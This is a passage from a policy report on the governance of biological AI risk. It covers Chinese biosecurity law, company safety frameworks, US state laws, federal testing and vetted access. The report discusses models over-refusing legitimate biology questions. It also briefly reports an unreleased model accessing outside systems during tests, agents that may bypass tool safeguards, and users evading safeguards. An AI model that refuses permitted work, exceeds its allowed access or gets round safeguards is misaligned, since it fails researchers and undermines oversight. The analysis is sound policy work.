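That is a good reason to make British law compatible with foreign rules, but it doesn't justify having no law. If Mehta and Hopkins are right about the influence of the American market, British suppliers that export to the United States may have to meet similar standards anyway, so a matching domestic law would cost them little extra. The law would matter more for suppliers with only British customers, because foreign rules may never apply to them. Parliament could also cover imports by requiring British buyers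 to use suppliers that screen, wherever those suppliers are based.

The government does not appear to have issued the voluntary guidelines that CLTR proposed for biological AI tools, so the choice between guidance and law has not really arisen for them. A British university preparing to release a biological foundation model can consult detailed official advice on buying DNA, but that advice does not cover what to assess before publishing the model's weights.

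## China's biosecurity law and AI safety rules

China's main biosecurity statute is the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The law took effect on 15 April 2021 and applies to research regardless of who funds it, but it does not mention AI. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers biological weapons, but it is only guidance. Several other instruments touch on either biosecurity or AI.

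| Instrument | Status | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law | Statute | Health, science and agriculture departments, at several levels of government |
| Dual-use export control list | Binding list under export control law | Ministry of Commerce |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | Statute | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), police and other regulators |
| Ethics review measures | Administrative rules, issued on trial | Institutions' own committees, supervised by ministries |
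| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Nobody, until a regulator turns it into a standard or rule |
| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | Voluntary model for codes of conduct | Institutions that adopt them |

### Risk classes, approvals and penalties

The Biosecurity Law classes biotechnology research and development as high, medium or low risk, according to its potential harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Whoever does the work must identify its risk class and watch for changes in the risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out medium-risk or high-risk work, and they must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. They also need a risk assessment, a plan to control the risk and an emergency plan.

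Pathogen experiments must also take place in a laboratory with the right level of protection, and work on highly pathogenic microorganisms needs approval from a provincial or national department. If the altered livestock virus in the earlier example counted as highly pathogenic, a Chinese company would need this approval even if it funded the work itself. Private individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory or experiment on pathogens.

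The law also requires anyone who buys or imports "important equipment" or "special biological factors" on the official control lists to register and report the purchase. Individuals may not buy or hold these items. This ban is stricter than the EU proposal, which would let an individual try to show a legitimate need.

The law requires ministries to write control lists and directories that assign kinds of research to risk classes, but the ministries do not appear to have published either. A laboratory therefore cannot tell from the statute alone whether a benchtop synthesizer is controlled equipment. An older regulation, the State Science and Technology Commission's *基因工程安全管理办法* (1993), sorts genetic engineering into four safety classes, but it defines the field by physical techniques such as recombining DNA.

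The NPC Standing Committee set a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $143,000 to $1.43 million) for anyone who carries out prohibited biotechnology work. If the illegal gains reach 1 million yuan, the fine is 10 to 20 times the gains. Officials can also confiscate equipment and technical materials, and can ban the people responsible from such work for ten years or for life. Failing to follow the national safety norms for research brings a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan. An unregistered purchase of controlled equipment can bring a fine of up to 1 million yuan.

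### Whether the law reaches software and sequence designs

The chapter on biotechnology research does not mention software, AI models, sequence designs or publication, though the definitions could be read to include them. The NPC Standing Committee defined biotechnology research and development as work that involves "recognizing, transforming, synthesizing and using creatures". The Chinese word translated as "recognizing" can also mean understanding, and a model that predicts which hosts a virus can infect arguably helps scientists understand an organism. In the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (NPC Standing Committee, 2020), the list of covered activities also ends with a general entry for other activities related to biosecurity. On this reading, a university that trained such a model would have to work out its risk class and might need approval.

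The law also allows a narrower reading, because it defines "biological factors" as animals, plants, microorganisms, toxins and other bioactive substances, and a sequence in a computer file is none of these. The risk directories could settle this by including or excluding computational work. Until they do, the narrower reading seems more likely in practice, because most of the detailed duties concern laboratories, samples and equipment.

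The articles on weapons are broader. Article 61 prohibits helping others "in any way" to develop or acquire biological weapons, which would plausibly include giving a design to someone known to want such a weapon. Article 62 requires departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could serve bioterrorism or weapons programmes. Officials could control a particular AI tool by listing it, but either article would be hard to apply to an unlisted model that a developer releases in good faith.

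Export controls provide a more direct route. The Ministry of Commerce's *中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单* is a single list of controlled goods and technology that absorbed an earlier list of biological items. It divides each industrial category into five types of item, one of which is software. A biological model could therefore be listed as software, but this does not mean that any has been.

Human genetic data is the one area where the Biosecurity Law clearly covers computer files. Anyone who gives this data to a foreign organisation must first report to the government and supply a copy. The Ministry of Science and Technology's detailed rules, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), cover gene and genome data but exclude protein, clinical, imaging and metabolic data. Responsibility for these rules passed to the National Health Commission in 2024, the year the legislature amended the Biosecurity Law, as NPC Observer's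 *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* records.

A Chinese hospital that wants to share human genomes with a foreign AI company must report the transfer. The same rules do not require a report from a laboratory that shares thousands of viral genomes, although its data would be far more useful for training a model on pathogens. This difference makes sense if the purpose is to protect a national resource, and the law does claim state sovereignty over China's human genetic resources, but the reporting duty does little to prevent the design of a dangerous virus.

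### The Cybersecurity Law and the AI safety framework

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that a new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure. The amendment also strengthens ethical oversight and risk monitoring, according to CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight*. These provisions mainly direct the government and contain nothing specific to biology.

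The amended law's higher fines are for network security failures. If the consequences are grave enough, fines can reach 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for other network operators. A company might be liable for letting an intruder copy a large collection of sensitive pathogen data, but it could train a model on that data and publish the weights without breaching these security duties.

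The AI Safety Governance Framework directly addresses biological misuse. The standards committee TC260 publishes it under the guidance of the CAC, China's main internet and AI regulator. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call version 2.0, published in September 2025, perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in dual-use knowledge. The framework lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk and notes that terrorists might obtain such knowledge from AI systems that look up documents while answering. Its proposed countermeasures include keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training.

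Removing dangerous training data suits a chatbot better than a biological model. A developer can remove texts about weapons without making a chatbot much less useful. But the viral genomes that might give a biological model dangerous capabilities are also needed for vaccine research, so somebody has to decide which ones to exclude.

The framework is weaker on open-weight models. It says that criminals could retrain them for malicious purposes. Sheehan and Singer find its countermeasure unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of security flaws that spread from one model to others. That would not require developers to consider biological misuse before releasing a model's weights.

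Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three criteria for assigning them: the system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of its use. Each sector's regulator is supposed to adapt the scheme. A health regulator could assign a virus design tool a high risk level because of its use, but a small specialised tool might score low on intelligence and scale, much as it would fall below a compute threshold in the EU.

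TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It updates the risk categories and countermeasures. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the largest structural change is separate treatment of AI agents and of AI in robots and other machines. The framework advises that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve high-risk operations. If regulators applied this advice to automated laboratories, the approval step would resemble the one that Luhachack and colleagues recommend.

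The new version still consists of recommendations, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson cited in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But Chinese guidance can become binding fairly quickly. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster than the United States.

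### Ethics review and the Tianjin Guidelines

Ethics review is the most likely way for a Chinese institution to examine a biological model before building it. In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology, a military science commission and eight other government and scientific bodies issued trial measures for ethics review in *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). The measures cover research on people and animals. They also cover work that involves neither, if it may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

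Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for their own ethics reviews. Under the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (科技伦理审查办法（试行）, 2023), an organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. An annex requires a second review by outside experts for some projects, including attempts to synthesise new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment.

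A committee could therefore review a plan to train a model on viral genomes, which the US policy of July 2026 would leave to ordinary scientific review. But someone first has to recognise that the project is sensitive. A committee used to clinical trials may see no ethical problem in software that involves no patients, and the measures are worded too generally to show which predictions about a virus deserve attention. The second review is more likely to apply once a team plans to make a new organism.

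The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) rely on scientists' own judgement. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, developed them after China promoted a code of conduct in talks on the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists from about 20 countries contributed, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines.

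The guidelines contain ten principles for institutions to use when they write or revise their own codes of conduct. Under these principles, scientists should respect the law, consider possible misuse at every stage of their research, and weigh benefits against harms when they share results. Institutions should train their staff and prevent harmful use of their expertise and facilities. Other principles concern research participants, public engagement and international cooperation. The principles are general enough to cover work with protein models as well as bacterial cultures, but they identify no dangerous capabilities and carry no penalties. An institution has to turn them into specific rules before anyone can check compliance.

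Zhang Weiwen, who directs the Tianjin University centre behind the guidelines, has also written in favour of more specific controls. In *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) observe that DNA synthesis is producing more and more genes and microorganisms that are hard to classify, and that AI is accelerating this trend. They argue that regulators need tools to supplement and gradually replace fixed lists, and present synthesis screening as one such tool. Their criticism also applies to the Biosecurity Law, whose purchase controls depend on lists.

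### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight general-purpose models, so their practices affect users outside China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed AI developers and found no published safety framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Such a framework normally states which biological abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The finding is a year old, and because it concerns public documents, it does not show that the companies did no testing.

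In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which also releases open-weight models, issued a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including from biological misuse. When the laboratory tested a range of models that month, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risk, but it cautioned that firmer conclusions would need more detailed study. A year later, the laboratory's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reported weaknesses in biological safeguards across 14 Chinese and American models, both open-weight and proprietary. Testing before release is especially important for the Chinese developers that publish their weights, because nobody can recall weights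 once they are released.

All these assessments concern general-purpose models. They do not show how Chinese developers of biological foundation models choose their training data or decide what to release. A chatbot's record of refusing dangerous questions is also a poor guide to the risks of a biological model such as LucaOne, which Alibaba researchers trained on DNA, RNA and protein sequences and released openly.

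### Written duties and public enforcement

The best-known Chinese enforcement cases in biology predate the Biosecurity Law. In 2018 the science ministry published penalties against several organisations for breaking the rules on human genetic resources. One of them, a subsidiary of the genomics company BGI, had sent genetic information abroad over the internet without permission. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, after he edited the genes of embryos that became babies. These cases show that Chinese authorities will punish both researchers and companies, and that sending data abroad online without permission can be enough for a penalty.

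The two cases reveal much less about the current law's approval system, and neither involved an AI model or a designed sequence. It is unclear how often officials inspect computational research, or whether any developer has had to file a biological model for approval. Part of the record may never become public, because the Biosecurity Law keeps information classified as a state secret confidential and the Central Military Commission regulates the armed forces' biosecurity work separately.

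Official priorities also suggest that biological AI is not yet a main target of enforcement. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI regulations so far. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists six risks from AI that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described in September 2026. They include political manipulation, cyberattacks and leaks of secrets, but not biological misuse.

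Chinese policy researchers have given the subject more attention. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examine how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse AI and how domestic measures could reduce the danger. Under the Biosecurity Law, ministries can already act on such concerns by specifying in the risk directories which computational projects need approval. Publishing those directories would also let developers of harmless biological tools know that they have nothing to file. Publication would not necessarily make foreign collaboration easier, because the US ban on funding research in countries of concern depends on where the work takes place, regardless of how well the host country regulates it.

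## AI companies' safety frameworks and the state laws behind them

In the United States, the companies that build the largest general-purpose models decide for themselves which biological abilities call for special safeguards, and they publish these decisions in safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, issued the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now make published frameworks enforceable but leave most of the content to the companies.

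### How a framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might help a person do. The company tests each new model against the threshold before release. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule that out, the company has to add safeguards. In biology, these usually include automated filters that block dangerous requests, and sometimes limits on who may use the model.

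Companies cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so their tests measure related skills. The tests include sets of questions, simulated research tasks and red-teaming, in which specialists see what help they can get from the model. Anthropic runs its tests without the additional safeguards in its products, because it could not see what the model can do if those safeguards blocked answers.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which require much rarer expertise.

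On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarizes how it applied these thresholds to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. As a precaution, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that the company had conservatively put in that class. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold.

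Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. Expert testers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic reasoned that a model with these faults could not replace a scarce specialist.

Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than CB-1 models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Besides blocking help with weapons, its safeguards restrict some dual-use biology research. A biologist may therefore get an answer from a weaker Claude model to a question that Opus 5.5 will not answer.

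The CB-2 decision has become harder to make. Anthropic's June 2026 card *Claude Fable 5* (a card is a published report on a model's tests) calls the finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, points out how heavily the decision relied on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are hard to repeat for every release. Anthropic used only automated tests for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

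### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's main framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI first applied the High level in biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. The framework sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into three tiers. A tier 1 model offers little beyond what people can already find. A tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which is also how OpenAI defines High. A tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could use connected tools and equipment to engineer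 one from start to finish without human intervention.

OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This baseline is fixed, so a model cannot drop out of tier 2 just because rival chatbots now offer the same help.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organizations on 30 October 2026. It used test scores to help classify the model's capability as High. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model correctly answered 78.3 per cent of the questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge that safety training might conceal, the score rose to 85.0 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The model passed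 three of four such markers.

Scores like these depend on the test conditions. On the same day, OpenAI lowered a biology score for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. The outside evaluator had let Astra, but not the comparison models, search the web.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known weapons | CB-1 | High, or tier 2 |
| New weapons | CB-2 | Critical, or tier 3 |
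| Recent example | Opus 5.5: treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | GPT-Rosalind-6: High, below Critical |

Under its Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable, through what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It may consult outside experts but does not promise to do so for every model.

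### What a company can change by itself

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its general pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the change.

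GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the changes and how other companies react. Honesty helps outsiders, who can plan around a promise only if they know its limits. But a commitment that weakens under competition offers the least protection when several companies are competing closely, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

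ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. The old text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

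The new wording looks harder to meet. ConductAtlas found the change in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, and Anthropic made its close decision on Mythos 5 in June. Because of this timing, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Mythos 5 would have passed under the earlier wording, but the timing does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model.

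OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

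Companies can also use this freedom to become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

### The evidence on novices

CB-1 and High both depend on how much a model helps a novice. The most direct evidence comes from the randomized trial mentioned earlier, which Hong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet for a series of laboratory tasks modelled on virus research. In the language-model group 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core work, against 6.6 per cent (about five) in the internet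 group.

With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

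The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it provides little evidence about people who already have some training.

Evidence from computer-based tasks suggests the opposite. In the study that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with language models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Models have also improved since the laboratory trial. The score of OpenAI's biology model on tasks supplied by practising scientists rose from 44.0 to 61.3 per cent between its last two versions, according to Infobae. These are the company's own results, from the setting that allowed the most reasoning.

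Better answers from a model do not necessarily make someone better at handling cells, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Until someone does, companies must either wait for proof of the risk or restrict models that may not need restricting. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to restrict, which seems reasonable given the harm a mistake could do. But a new trial would show whether the restrictions fit the risk, and it would cost very little compared with training a model.

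### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its main duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights and how they use outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical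 safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to match California's approach more closely, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 also gives legal force to published frameworks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
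| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own safety framework. Previously, the company risked only its reputation. The change affects the legal status of documents such as OpenAI's Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with California's SB 53 and which also serves as a public summary under the EU Code of Practice.

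A company can still change its safety framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but does not set a minimum standard for biological safeguards. A developer whose model had passed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and then release the model. Critics could compare the published versions, and for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, that scrutiny may matter more than a fine of $1 million.

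Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a breach. An attorney general cannot easily judge whether a company ran its biological tests properly, so employees who report problems are an important source of information, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation.

Neither California nor New York prohibits releasing a model's weights. A large developer of open-weight models has the same duty as other large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But if its framework relies on filters and user checks, the developer has to explain how the risk will stay acceptable once anyone can run the model without them.

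### Why universities and small companies fall outside

A university laboratory training a model to predict which animal viruses could infect people would use far less than 10²⁶ operations, as even Evo 2's developers did, though its university might have revenue above $500 million. A small biology company would normally fall below both thresholds. SB 53 also covers only foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a specialized tool might not count even if it were much larger.

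The exclusion spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork designed for companies with large legal departments. But it leaves the same gap for specialized models as the AI Act does. The university can release its virus model without writing anything, even though a company with a mediocre chatbot may have to publish its approach to biological weapons.

If the university instead uses a commercial chatbot for the project, the state laws still place no duty on the university. It has to follow the company's terms of use, and the company can cut off its access.

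### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government lacks broad legal authority over AI, so it tests models through agreements with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is responsible for this testing.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing matters in biology because government specialists may have information about weapons that a company cannot lawfully see.

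CAISI's conclusions do not bind anyone. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The Commerce Department did use export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer attributes that decision to a contest for influence around the president, in which CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect.

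The public can no longer see much of the centre's work either, because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence or suppress findings on subjects such as bioweapons. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

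On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A competent auditor could check whether a company had tested a model as its framework requires, which state officials would struggle to do. But the accord is voluntary, and a company would face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

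Anthropic has proposed stronger requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, it published a policy framework in June 2026 under which developers would test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish the results and answer to a government agency. This would address the main weakness of the state laws if the agency could reject inadequate thresholds as well as punish breaches.

### Agents that operate biological tools

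Most company tests began with the simple case of a person asking a chatbot for help. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators also test agents together with the biological tools they can operate.

AI agents can make rules that restrict a single tool less effective. If a developer keeps a biological model private or leaves sensitive data out of its training, a capable agent may reproduce part of the missing ability using published science and open software. The Forum also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools will not be enough, because agents may bypass them. It wants evaluators to test whether agents can reproduce restricted abilities and bypass safeguards.

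A framework for agents therefore has to cover their actions as well as the conversation. The Forum recommends that companies monitor the tools an agent calls, the code it runs and the data it opens, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a worrying project. For riskier work, it suggests extra authorization, records and human review. Companies could also open these agent functions to trusted users working on defensive research before offering them more widely.

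The Forum's members can do this only for their own agents. The Forum accepts that they cannot monitor the wider supply of biological tools, so it also looks to measures outside the companies, such as DNA synthesis screening.

OpenAI's tier 3 explicitly includes a model that completes the whole engineering process through connected equipment, and CB-2 applies to a model that can replace rare human expertise. Both would cover an extremely capable agent, but neither describes the more likely intermediate case, in which an agent competently operates a specialist tool for someone who could not have used it alone. Companies would have to count that case as help to a novice under CB-1 or tier 2, so their tests for those thresholds need to include biological tools.

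### Refusals and vetted access

Biologists complain that safeguards meant to stop attackers also block ordinary research. A vaccine scientist needs to know how a virus escapes immunity, but someone with bad intentions could ask the same thing, and a filter based only on the question cannot reliably tell the two people apart.

It is hard to measure how often AI models refuse biologists' questions. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions on OpenAI's test of biological risk knowledge, but the test concentrates on sensitive subjects, so this figure is not the refusal rate for biologists in general. A pathogen laboratory works on those subjects every day, while a plant breeder may never have a question refused.

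In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models, including restrictions on users in certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. The episode shows that the safeguards failed to stop these users. It also supports the biologists' complaint, since people with real research to do apparently found the restrictions worth avoiding.

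The companies use managed access, which applies different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is available to the public but blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has safeguards suited to work in these fields, and scientists can get it only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes.

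GPT-Rosalind-6 likewise has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but different limits on what it answers and who can use it. It refused 9.4 per cent of the questions on the biological risk test, about a third of Astra's rate. An organization that wants access must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use, and proper control over who can log in. Qualified staff must review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or another important decision. This review helps with biosafety as well as biosecurity, because it may catch an honest mistake.

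Approved users still encounter some refusals. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8 per cent of the same questions, so existing customers received a more capable model that refused more often.

Managed access works best for organizations with security staff, lawyers and a public record, such as the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, which were among OpenAI's early customers. OpenAI also has a plan for academic laboratories, but a small group may find it hard to document its governance, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. Scientists in countries that a company does not serve may have no way to apply.

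Checking users is still better than giving everyone the same filter, because a company learns far more from a user's identity and purpose than from the wording of a question. The fairness of these checks depends on decisions each company makes privately. A shared standard for vetting laboratories, with published criteria and a way to appeal, would spare researchers from proving their legitimacy separately to every provider. It would also make it harder for a company to favour large customers in the name of safety.

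## The protein designers' code of commitments

AI companies can vet their customers because they run the models themselves. University laboratories make much of the world's protein design software and usually give it away. In March 2024 leading scientists in the field published a code of conduct, Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments*. Researchers sign its ten voluntary commitments as individuals, whereas the Tianjin Guidelines are a model for institutions to adapt.

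### From a summit to 186 signatures

The code grew out of an October 2023 meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. The institute's page *Responsible AI in Protein Science* calls it the first AI safety summit focused on protein science. Academics, ethicists, science publishers and officials from the White House science office attended. In UW Medicine's *AI safety summit on protein design* (2023), the organizers promised voluntary guidelines that might include, for example, a duty to report research that raises concerns.

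A task force then drafted the text. Its ten authors include Lynda Stuart, who was the institute's executive director; Jeffrey Gray, a protein modeller at Johns Hopkins University; and Claudia Emerson, who directs an ethics institute at McMaster University. They unveiled it in Boston on 8 March 2024, at a conference of Rosetta Commons, a community of laboratories that develops protein modelling software. More than 90 researchers had signed by then, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024).

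A week later there were 154 signatories, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). The total reached 186 by 24 April 2025, so only 32 more people signed in the 13 months after the first week. The organizers invite senior researchers to sign, and they list other backers separately as supporters.

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, the geneticist George Church, and six scientists at Chinese institutions. GeekWire noted that nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signers, but two of its researchers had signed by April 2025. Their signatures bind them personally, not the company.

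### The ten commitments

The code starts from the view that the benefits of current protein design tools far outweigh the potential for harm. Openness is a guiding principle rather than one of the ten commitments. Under the code, developers should release their software openly by default, look for serious risks beforehand, and limit access if they find one they cannot resolve. The code also warns scientists not to exaggerate risks as an excuse for secrecy.

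| | Commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do research that benefits society, and avoid work likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | No, because it rests on the scientist's own forecast |
| 2 | Support the response to outbreaks and other emergencies | Partly: published vaccine work is visible, but the code sets no minimum |
| 3 | Buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Yes, but only with access to purchase records |
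| 4 | Support better methods of DNA screening | Partly, through published research |
| 5 | Evaluate protein design software and reduce any meaningful risks | Only if the developer publishes the evaluation |
| 6 | Support better methods of evaluating software | Partly, through published research |
| 7 | Review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Partly: outsiders may learn that a meeting took place, but not what it covered |
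| 8 | Report concerning research practices | No, because nobody can count the reports that scientists should have made |
| 9 | Communicate the benefits and risks of research | Yes, by reading papers and software documentation |
| 10 | Revise the code as needed and share it with newcomers | Yes for revisions, less easily for teaching |

Commitment 3 is the most precise, since a supplier either screens its orders or does not. The code suggests that scientists could share a list of suitable suppliers and journals could make screening a condition of publication.

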